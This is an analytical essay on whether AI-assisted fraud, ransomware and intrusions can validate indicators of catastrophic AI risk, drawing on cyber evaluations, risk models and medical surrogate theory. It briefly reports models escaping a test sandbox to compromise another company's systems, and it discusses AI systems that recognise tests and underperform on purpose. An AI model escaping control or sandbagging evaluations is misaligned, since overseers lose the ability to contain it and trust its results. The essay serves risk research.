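# Can smaller AI harms that have already happened validate indicators of catastrophic AI risk?

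## Risk indicators and the outcomes they are meant to predict

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The results serve as risk indicators, which are measurements that people treat as signs of how likely a future harm is. Companies use these indicators to decide which safeguards a new system needs, and lawmakers have begun to write this practice into law. But the disasters have not happened, so nobody can check how well the indicators predict them.

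*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes validation as a basic problem for the whole field. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts on risk models, which are structured estimates of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Modelers usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what later happened, as actuaries compare flood models with flood records. Nobody can show that a model of AI catastrophe is valid in this way, because there is no record of such catastrophes and the point of building the model is to prevent them. Near misses could help, but Jackson and colleagues add that they are poorly documented. Workshop participants discussed some partial remedies, including experiments that check single components of a risk model.

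A different proposal is to test indicators against harms that already occur. Criminals use AI for fraud and break-ins, and governments and others use it in influence campaigns. Such harms occur often enough to count, so researchers can use them as intermediate outcomes in place of a catastrophe. Medical researchers call this kind of substitute a surrogate outcome. For example, a trial of a drug to prevent strokes may measure blood pressure, because strokes are rare and waiting for them would take years.

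### Capability evaluations and uplift studies

A capability evaluation is a controlled test of what an AI system can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the best-known ones on simulated computer networks. One of the networks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's systems with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, starting once the attacker has a foothold inside the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The testers have an AI model attack the network, count the steps it completes, and average the count over ten runs.

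The scores have climbed quickly. In AISI's tests with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

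An uplift study measures people. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they had before, so the researchers need a comparison group that works without the AI. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, includes a simple example. Non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with a leading AI model and some with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. (Odds are not probabilities. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, a ratio of 4.7 would put the AI group at a little over one in two.)

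A feasible protocol still has to be carried out in the laboratory. Other researchers had 153 participants attempt that work and found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed its several stages. The "uplift" measured for a given danger therefore depends on which of the tasks involved the researchers chose to test.

### From test result to safeguard

Developers mostly use these results by comparing them with thresholds they fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "Critical", it needs safeguards while it is still in development. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological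 or nuclear weapons.

A developer may act on evidence that falls well short of a clear warning. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). That may well have been the right decision, but it means that indicators of unknown quality already affect how companies release models, and false alarms have downsides too.

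California now requires part of this by law. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and what mitigations they apply. In response, OpenAI (2026) published a document showing how its practices, which are still based on the *Preparedness Framework*, correspond to the law.

Thresholds use an indicator crudely, since a model is either over the line or under it. Risk modellers try to get a quantity out of it. In a method that Jackson and colleagues review, by Malcolm Murray of the organisation SaferAI and others, the calculation has roughly this shape:

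expected damage per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Historical data supply the starting value for each term. Experts then look at a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and estimate how much a model with that score would change each term. If they judge that it raises only the probability of success, from 10 to 15 percent, expected damage rises by half. That increase depends entirely on the experts' inference from the benchmark score to 15 percent, so outcome data would be most useful for checking that inference.

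### How far apart the small and large harms are

SB 53 also contains the most concrete legal definition of catastrophe available. Under the statute, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Jackson and colleagues give the first figure as more than 50 deaths, but serious injuries count as well. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the incident must be of one of three kinds:

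- the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The words about oversight exclude many cases. A gang that has a chatbot write its emails but runs the fraud itself falls outside the second category, however much it steals. Most of the AI-related crime that one could count is probably directed by humans in this way, so it differs from a catastrophe as the law defines it in kind as well as in size. To compare size alone, it is simpler to drop the list of kinds and define a catastrophe as any single event with mass deaths or losses of a billion dollars or more.

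The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints about online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to list AI-related complaints separately. The averages and the last column below are calculated from the report's totals.

| AI-related complaints, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss | Average cases per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
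| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | about $40,000 | about 25,000 |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | about $145,000 | about 6,900 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | about $224,000 | about 4,500 |
| Data breach | 60 | $4.3 million | about $72,000 | about 14,000 |

Business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment, has the highest average loss. It would still take about 4,500 such cases to reach the sum that SB 53 sets for a single incident, and all the AI-related losses of the year combined fall short of it. The typical loss is probably smaller than the average, because a few very large losses pull the average up. These figures are rough, partly because many victims do not notice that AI played a part, but no plausible correction would close a gap of three or four orders of magnitude. The figures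 also do not measure deaths and injuries, which SB 53 covers with a separate threshold.

### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts the outcome it is meant to forecast. People easily confuse it with two other qualities of a good test.

Repeatability means that the same system, tested again in the same way, gets about the same score. Jackson and colleagues observe that the designers of most current evaluations aimed for reproducible results and comparisons between models, under simplified conditions. Repeatable scores are useful, but they can still be wrong, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. Scores can also change when the test method changes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software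 flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them on repeated attempts. Anyone relating scores to crime has to decide which of these numbers to use as the indicator.

The other virtue is realism, meaning that the test resembles the situation it stands for. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Adding both would make the test more realistic, but would not by itself show whether models with higher scores are later involved in more attacks. That also depends on who wants to attack, what they can obtain, and how the targets respond. In September 2026, the security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded from the model's performance against test targets that its offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems. That reasoning may be sound,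 but the conclusion is a forecast and can't be scored until there are outcomes to compare it with.

A test can also predict well without being realistic. A credit score looks nothing like a loan, but lenders trust it because they have compared millions of scores with later defaults. To establish predictive validity for an AI risk indicator, researchers would need to compare its readings with counts of later harms in the same way, and show that the readings improve on forecasts made without them. Test scores have risen steeply since 2024, but so have many other things, so a rise in harms over the same period would be weak evidence that the scores predict harm.

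### The two links

Using smaller harms to validate warnings of catastrophe requires two inferences. The first is that higher indicator scores go with more, or more damaging, AI-assisted crime. The second is that an indicator that forecasts these smaller harms also forecasts catastrophe. If scores are unrelated to fraud and intrusions, those harms don't support the indicator. If scores forecast fraud very well but fraud is unrelated to catastrophe, the scores are useful to banks but don't strengthen the warnings of catastrophe.

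It is tempting to think that two fairly strong links must add up to at least a weak chain. They need not. Write *a* for the correlation between indicator and small harm, and *b* for the correlation between small harm and catastrophe risk. The correlation between the indicator and catastrophe risk can then be as low as

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, which is high for social science, the minimum is 0.49 − 0.51, or slightly below zero. The two correlations guarantee a positive correlation between the first and last variables only when *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1. In practice that correlation would usually be well above the minimum, but showing that it is requires a further argument about causes.

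The case for using small harms to validate indicators of catastrophic risk rests on the severity ladder assumption, which holds that small and large harms share causes, so what predicts the small ones also predicts the large ones. This looks reasonable for cyberattacks if attackers who want to bring down a power grid are held back by lacking the same skill that lets a model break into a small firm. It looks much less reasonable when the small harm is a romance scam and the large one is an engineered pathogen.

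The two links also require different evidence. The main obstacle to testing the link from indicator to small harm is attribution, or establishing that AI was used in an incident and what difference it made. Jackson and colleagues note that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. Investigators could still gather the data with enough effort.

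Researchers cannot collect direct data on the link from small harm to catastrophe because no AI catastrophe has happened, so *b* has no estimate. The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from reasoning about causes, the records of other industries, and precursors, which are events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe and then stop. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS treats the episode as an early case of dangerous capability and loss of control occurring together. The episode killed nobody, but it included a model evading its developer's control, which is on California's list. Fraud complaints would not have revealed this, however many there were.

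Supporters of the proposal argue that indicators should be tested on harms that people can count, since an indicator with some record of forecasting is better than one with none. Opponents argue that catastrophes would come from different actors facing different obstacles, so success at predicting small harms would be weak evidence that an indicator can predict catastrophes, and might give people false confidence.

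## The case for testing indicators against smaller harms

Supporters argue that small harms can show that an indicator is wrong, even if they can never show that it is right about catastrophes. Suppose a developer warns that a model is dangerous because it breaks into simulated company networks. If it can do the same to real networks, criminals who get hold of it should break into more companies, or do so faster or with less skill. If several such models circulate for years and none of this happens, then either the test measures something that attackers don't need, or attackers lack something that the test left out. Supporters see no reason to trust an indicator on rare harms if it cannot predict frequent ones, so anyone who still cites the test score to warn about attacks on power grids would need a new argument.

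Testing an indicator against smaller harms works only when the indicator's warning implies something about those harms. For example, a model's ability to help design a pathogen does not imply that romance scams will increase, so flat scam figures would not count against a test of that ability.

The forecast also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give this as a reason for putting numbers on risk. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute, but if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly estimates don't change, its builders know they have something to review. Murray and colleagues concede that there is still little data on harm directly traceable to AI, which limits such checks for now.

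### Steps that small and large attacks share

Supporters also argue that small attacks are some evidence about large ones, because the two share many steps. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints (the gateways staff use to log in remotely), entered company networks, collected passwords, wrote malware that evades detection, copied sensitive data and drafted the ransom notes.

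*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) includes a hypothetical attack on a large American electricity company. State hackers enter through an undisclosed flaw in the company's VPN, obtain administrator rights and spread through the network. Up to this point they do roughly what the extortionist did. Then they cross from the office computers into the systems that run the grid and, on a signal, open the breakers at about 30 substations. About a million customers lose power and the direct losses run to billions of dollars, which would make it a catastrophe.

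The probability that the grid attack succeeds is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the probability of completing the steps it shares with extortion and *q* is the probability of then completing the rest. If AI doubles *p* and doesn't change *q*, the grid attack becomes twice as likely to succeed. Data on extortion could therefore show how much AI multiplies the risk, but not how large the risk is. If *q* is close to zero, the risk is still close to zero after doubling. The argument also assumes that AI helps as much against a well-defended utility as against a small firm. This is the severity ladder assumption in a narrower form that one can examine step by step.

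### Prentice's conditions for a valid surrogate

Medical researchers have thought longest about when one outcome can stand in for another. They once tended to accept a surrogate outcome if it correlated well with the outcome that mattered. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) set a stricter standard, requiring that a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome.

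This section uses the notation of *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), in which *Z* is the treatment, *S* is the surrogate and *T* is the true outcome. Prentice states the conditions for rates that change over time. The table below leaves out the timing and gives an AI version in the last column. In that version, *Z* is the evaluation score of the best model that attackers can obtain, *S* is the number of AI-assisted attacks in a year, and *T* is a catastrophe.

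| Condition | Drug against high blood pressure | Cyber evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| P(*T* given *S* and *Z*) = P(*T* given *S*) | Patients with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a stroke, whichever drug they took | Years with the same number of attacks carry the same risk of catastrophe, whatever the score |
| P(*T* given *S*) ≠ P(*T*) | Blood pressure predicts strokes | The number of attacks predicts catastrophes |
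| The average of P(*T* given *S*) differs with *Z* | The drug's effect on blood pressure changes the average risk of a stroke | The extra attacks that come with a higher score change the average risk of catastrophe |

Nobody assigns evaluation scores to years at random, the way researchers assign drugs to patients in a trial. Prentice extends the conditions to exposures that people choose for themselves, so applying them to evaluation scores is legitimate, but researchers would have to account for everything else that changed along with the scores.

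The most demanding condition, in the top row, is that the treatment affects the true outcome only through the surrogate. This is probably false for AI, because a government could use a very capable model to attack another country's grid without adding to the count of ordinary crime.

In the earlier example, two correlations of 0.7 did not guarantee a positive correlation between score and catastrophe risk. They would if the condition held. If the score is related to catastrophe risk only through attacks, and the relationships are linear, the correlation must be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The supporters' argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that the small harms lie on the main route to the large one, and a larger sample of small harms cannot establish that claim.

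Prentice's discussion of breast-cancer screening shows how hard it can be to choose what to count. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer in place of deaths. The category had to be broad enough that the cancers outside it were almost harmless, but narrow enough that women inside it faced the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. These aims conflict, and someone counting cyberattacks has the same difficulty. Counting only intrusions at power companies omits other routes to catastrophe, while including every phishing email mixes incidents with very different risks.

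A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, counts of intrusions might help validate tests of hacking ability but would be useless for tests of biological knowledge.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many surrogates would qualify, and some that doctors trusted later failed. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of possible eye-based surrogates for brain disease, calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Many statisticians now pool trials instead, as Weir and Taylor explain, and measure how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome, but this still requires trials in which researchers observed both.

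Supporters can answer that they don't need a surrogate in Prentice's sense, because they aren't proposing to declare a model safe when attacks are few. They want to know whether the scores predict anything at all, and testing the link from indicator to small harm is enough for that. The reply is fair, but it means that passing the test gives some reason to trust an indicator only about cybercrime. Any reason to trust it about catastrophe has to come from the argument about shared steps.

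### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Testing an indicator this way requires turning it into a forecast of harm. The most detailed attempt is the set of cyber risk models that Murray and others at SaferAI published in December 2025. The models cover nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. One covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In these attacks, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment.

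Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly losses without AI:

10 criminal groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million

Each input combines several estimates. To get ten groups, they started with about 700 ransomware affiliates and assumed that 200 were gangs of about ten people. They kept the 40 percent that attack companies of this size, then the 40 percent of those that both steal and encrypt data, then the 29 percent that get in through a software flaw. Their plausible range is 1 to 40 groups. To estimate the success rate, they took the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and multiplied together the probabilities of success at each step. For example, they gave attackers a 65 percent chance of spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network.

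The risk model uses two benchmarks to represent AI capability. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and summarised an AI system's results as the hardest task it can solve. This summary is rough. For example, an OpenAI system had solved five BountyBench tasks, with ranks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so Murray and colleagues treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

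To link tasks to probabilities, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated factors in the ransomware model, assuming that attackers have an AI that can solve a given task and all easier ones. They discussed their estimates in a workshop and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five invented experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the resulting ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

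The simulated experts also worked through the ransomware model. The table below gives their most likely values, and its last column lists data that could be compared with them.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that nearly saturates the benchmarks | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 | Counts of active groups |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% | Controlled trials |
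| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% | Records of ransom negotiations and payments |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | about $700,000 | about $760,000 | Surveys of victims |

In this model, the chance that a victim pays depends on the Cybench score, because results on the cryptography puzzles are treated as some evidence of how well an attacker can encrypt files. Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiation, and several of their human experts found it hard to generalise from the tasks to this step. A test against outcomes might well show that the Cybench score doesn't help predict whether victims pay.

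Total ransoms and recovery costs are the most promising outputs to compare with observed losses. The number of attempts is much harder to check because failed attacks mostly go unreported. Murray and colleagues have made one such comparison. They estimate that their ten groups would collect about $20 million in ransoms a year, or about $600 million worldwide if everyone in the business earned as much per head. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but it applies only to the estimate without AI, and errors in several inputs could have cancelled out.

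To test the indicator, researchers would compare the predicted *change* in losses with the observed change. The human experts expected AI to raise total losses far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much, although both groups used the same baseline and the same two benchmarks. A few years of good loss data could rule out at least one of these forecasts. For now, Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

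Even an excellent fit would mainly support the link between the indicators and small harms. The experts estimated average damage, and Murray and colleagues warn that people are bad at judging rare, extreme losses in this way.

### Checking one component at a time

A failed forecast of total losses does not show which input was wrong. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues propose checking single components of a risk model, which they call partial validation. Their example is an uplift study with novice hackers. Researchers would compare the study's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model, because afterwards the comparison would no longer be independent.

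The simulated experts expected AI to raise the chance of spreading through a network from 65 to 70 percent. By the usual standards (80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level), a trial would need about 1,400 people in each group to detect a difference that small. If AI raised the chance to 90 percent instead, a trial would need only about 40 people per group. Trials of a realistic size could therefore detect a serious underestimate, but they could not confirm the estimate itself.

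Trials also cannot show how many criminals will try, how often, or against whom. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can recruit elite state hackers for a realistic trial or measure systems that don't exist yet. Crime data cover some of what trials miss, which is a good reason to use both.

The workshop participants also suggested varying each input to see how much the final answer changes. This shows where an error would matter most, but not whether the model is right.

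### A test with frequent, mild outcomes

OpenAI was able to run a direct test on misbehaviour in chat, where outcomes are plentiful. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether outsiders without access to the company's private data could estimate how often its models misbehave in use. They took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. Another model graded the replies in 19 categories, from hateful content to lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

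On average, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 3.6, and 95 percent fell within a factor of about 11. The fit is loose, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. Predictions from OpenAI's own usage data had errors a little over half as large.

The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65. Part of this must be because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare in every model. Predicting which model will be worse within a single category is harder, and there the average rank correlation was 0.57, still well above chance. The old WildChat conversations also revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1. It called its search tool as if it were a calculator, about as often in these conversations as in real use.

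The method's errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. Nobody would have known where the indicator stopped working without the real usage data, and this is perhaps the best argument for testing against frequent outcomes.

However, the study's task is easier than forecasting crime, which requires predicting what criminals and their victims do as well as what a model writes.

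One result seems to bear on severe harms. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by their overall rate of misbehaviour on WildChat. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations to provoke deception and other high-stakes misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Mild misbehaviour may reveal a tendency to the severe kind, or ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, may drive much of the Petri score as well. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is correct. Petri is also only a test, so the agreement connects two indicators without showing that either predicts catastrophe.

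### What a sound validation study would need

Crime has many causes, and a researcher who looks through crime figures long enough will find some series that rises along with AI scores. To guard against this, researchers should publicly register their forecast and the rules for scoring it before the outcomes are known.

They also have to decide what counts as one observation. Comparing yearly totals with yearly scores gives very few observations, so it would be better to forecast each type of attack separately for each quarter. If models have improved much more at exploiting software flaws than at anything else, intrusions through software flaws should grow faster than intrusions with stolen passwords. A general rise in crime would be less likely to produce that pattern.

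Researchers also need to choose the time lag between indicator and harm in advance. Criminals may take months to get access to a capable model and learn to use it, and nobody knows how many months. A researcher who tries twelve different lags, each with a 5 percent chance of a false match, has about a 46 percent chance of finding at least one false match if the tests are independent.

The test also needs a comparison forecast that ignores the indicator, such as one that extends the recent trend. Without it, an indicator could get credit for predicting what everyone expected. Finally, the test needs a scoring rule, and the logarithmic score is a good choice. Each forecaster gives a probability for every possible count, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the count that occurs. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

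In an invented example, there are two forecasts of the number of AI-assisted intrusions at a country's small manufacturers over six months. The trend forecast is 25 and the indicator-based forecast is 40. The actual number is 38.

If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing exactly *n* incidents when the forecast expects *m* is

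e^(−*m*) × *m*^*n* / *n*!

This gives 38 incidents a probability of 6.1 percent under the indicator-based forecast and 0.35 percent under the trend forecast. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio:

(40/25)^38 × e^(25 − 40) ≈ 17

The result is about 17 times as probable if the indicator-based forecast is right as it is if the trend forecast is right. Someone who had thought the trend forecast four times as likely to be right should now think the indicator-based forecast about four times as likely. Any count of 31 or below would have favoured the trend forecast instead.

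The ratio of 17 assumes that the incidents are independent. If attackers always hit two companies at a time, the 38 incidents are only 19 separate events, and the ratio falls to about 4. The ratio also compares only these two forecasts. A third forecaster who expected 38 incidents because a new law required companies to report them would have scored slightly better than the indicator. One success is therefore moderate evidence of a link between the indicator and small harms. The evidence would become strong if the indicator kept predicting better than rival forecasts across different types of attack and different periods.

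The 38 intrusions that occurred are no evidence for the link from small harm to catastrophe. Two people who trust the indicator on intrusions would both have expected 40, even if only one of them also trusts it on catastrophes, so the result doesn't favour either view. Waiting for catastrophes would hardly help. If one forecast puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 2 percent, a year without one favours the lower forecast by only 1.01 to 1. Reaching 17 to 1 would take about 280 such years.

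## The case that smaller harms say little about catastrophe

Suppose such a validation study finds that the indicator forecasts intrusions better than every rival for several years. Opponents of the proposal can accept that result and still object to the inference from small harms to catastrophe. Better crime statistics would not remove that objection.

### When the hard step is a different one

A hypothetical attack with two steps illustrates the problem. An attacker who completes step A can rob a small firm. To cause a catastrophe, the attacker must also complete step B, which comes after step A and is much harder. The table gives the chance of each outcome per attempt, at the start and after two different improvements in AI.

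| | Step A | Step B | Small harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| AI improves A | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| AI improves B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

If AI improves A, small harms quadruple, which any competent study would notice. As in the grid example, the chance of catastrophe rises by the same factor, but it starts so low that the expected number of catastrophes from 1,000 attempts rises only from 0.2 to 0.8. If AI improves B, the number of small harms doesn't change, but catastrophe becomes a hundred times as likely, so the expected number from 1,000 attempts rises from 0.2 to 20.

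A good test of B would do badly in the validation study because its scores would rise while crime stayed flat. A researcher who followed the rules would conclude that the test predicts nothing. Supporters would be right to exclude it from the study, since skill at B is unrelated to small harms. But the more important indicator would then have no outcome data.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the tiny starting value of B. Whether real catastrophes have a step like B is partly an empirical question. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 of the largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019. Attackers targeted login credentials in 46 of them, and in 22 they exploited software flaws that already had fixes. The institute concludes that the weaknesses behind ordinary incidents were also behind most of these large losses.

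This is evidence that small and large attacks share steps, but the sample includes only attacks that ended in an extreme loss. It excludes attackers who got in with a stolen password and then failed at something harder. The study therefore shows that extreme attacks usually include step A, but not that step A is what stops other attackers.

Supporters also reply that AI models tend to get better at many things at once, so a model that has improved at A has probably improved at B as well. Small harms would then carry some information about catastrophe even if B is the bottleneck, because both would depend on the model's general ability. But Barnett and Thiergart conclude that if one underlying improvement produces both the milder capability and the dangerous one, the two may arrive together. Evaluators would then get no warning period, even if the correlation is real.

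### People who want money and people who want damage

Most criminals want to make money and stay out of prison. In 2021 an attack by the ransomware gang DarkSide led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline. The gang then said it had only wanted money and would vet its partners' targets in future.

Someone who wants to kill many people or cripple a country makes different choices from a criminal who wants money at almost every point. They don't need a victim who can pay, they may not mind attention, and one success may be enough for them. AI can therefore help one group a lot and the other very little. Fluent phishing emails in forty languages raise a fraudster's income, but a military hacking unit already employs people who can write them. Most criminals also wouldn't want to attack a power grid, so if those with a capable model don't, that is only weak evidence that the model couldn't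 help them do it.

The loss data give this argument some support. State-affiliated groups caused about one in five of the extreme events that the Cyentia Institute studied but 43 percent of the losses, about three times as much per event as everyone else. Nearly a fifth of all the losses came from the 2017 NotPetya campaign, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence. The malware looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. Counts of ordinary extortion that spring would have given little reason to expect NotPetya.

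The best reply draws on the same data, in which more than half of the extreme losses came from attackers without known ties to a state. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* covers large incidents that hit many organisations at once. It attributes over $10 billion in losses to state-affiliated actors, but also attributes 44 percent of losses to ransomware, which is mostly criminal (although the category may include malware like NotPetya). Attackers who want only money can evidently do enormous damage, sometimes more than they intended.

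Researchers could also sort incidents by actor and test whether an indicator forecasts each group's attacks. They would probably need quite narrow groups. *From ransoms to ruin* (Ramjee and Leverett, 2025) found that even ransom payments do not follow one common distribution across ransomware strains. But sorting leaves very few cases in the most important group, state-affiliated attackers. They account for one in five of the 103 events, or about 20 attacks in five years, and fewer still may have involved AI. Hardly any of the attackers in these databases were trying to kill people, so this approach works for financial catastrophes but not for mass deaths.

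### Catastrophes with no smaller version

Using smaller harms to validate indicators of catastrophe requires incidents at many levels of severity. Cyberattacks range from a single stolen password to NotPetya, with many incidents in between. Some of the other disasters that people fear from AI have few or no smaller versions.

Deliberate biological attacks have been rare, with or without AI. The best-known American case, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people and used a disease that does not normally spread from person to person. With a contagious disease, the middle of the ladder is missing for a mathematical reason. Write *R* for the average number of people whom each infected person infects. As long as *R* is below 1, a single case leads on average to a total of

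1 / (1 − *R*)

cases, which is 2 if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1.5, the simplest epidemic models imply that an outbreak which takes hold, and which nobody checks, infects more than half the population. A modest difference in *R* separates a local cluster from a pandemic, and few outbreaks end up in between.

There is another reason that smaller harms might not precede loss of control over an AI system. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system could recognise a test and underperform on purpose. A system capable of that would also have a motive to avoid small, visible harms until it could cause a large one without being stopped.

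Safety plans usually assume that milder capabilities appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, grant that this is plausible in some cases. For example, a model will probably write basic programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can currently justify the assumption rigorously, because researchers understand too little about how capabilities arise. They add that few generations of models may come before the dangerous ones, which would leave little time to build a forecasting record.

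Even when small harms come first, reports of them can arrive late. Using dates from Advisen, a commercial database of cyber incidents, *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) found that incidents took an average of 182 days to be noticed and another 836 days to enter the database. Part of the second delay is because Advisen added many old cases years afterwards, and a dedicated reporting scheme could be much faster. Still, the two delays total nearly three years, and the average number of steps that leading models completed in AISI's simulated attack rose almost sixfold in half that time.

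When small cases are very rare, their absence is also hard to interpret. Suppose that small biological attacks normally happen once every ten years, and that an indicator implies AI has tripled the rate. The probability of five years without an attack is 61 percent if the indicator is wrong and 22 percent if it is right. Five years without an attack would therefore be evidence against the indicator, but by a ratio of less than 3 to 1, which would hardly persuade someone with good reasons to trust it.

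For these risks, supporters can look for precursors, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, instead of completed small harms. For biology, researchers can measure single steps in controlled trials. Supporters can also limit their proposal to cyberattacks, where smaller harms of increasing severity exist. Few people would dispute that narrower claim, but it would leave the biological indicators untested, which led several companies to add safeguards in 2025.

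### Surrogates that failed

Cardiologists once had good reasons to suppress irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced many extra beats, and several drugs reduced the extra beats, so doctors prescribed the drugs widely. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing whether the drugs saved lives.

The researchers first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. The main comparison was among patients in whom it did, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to continue with one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Most of the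 difference came from deaths due to irregular heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. There were 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The extra beats did predict death. But the drugs also affected the risk of death in a way that did not involve the beats, which violates the most demanding of Prentice's conditions.

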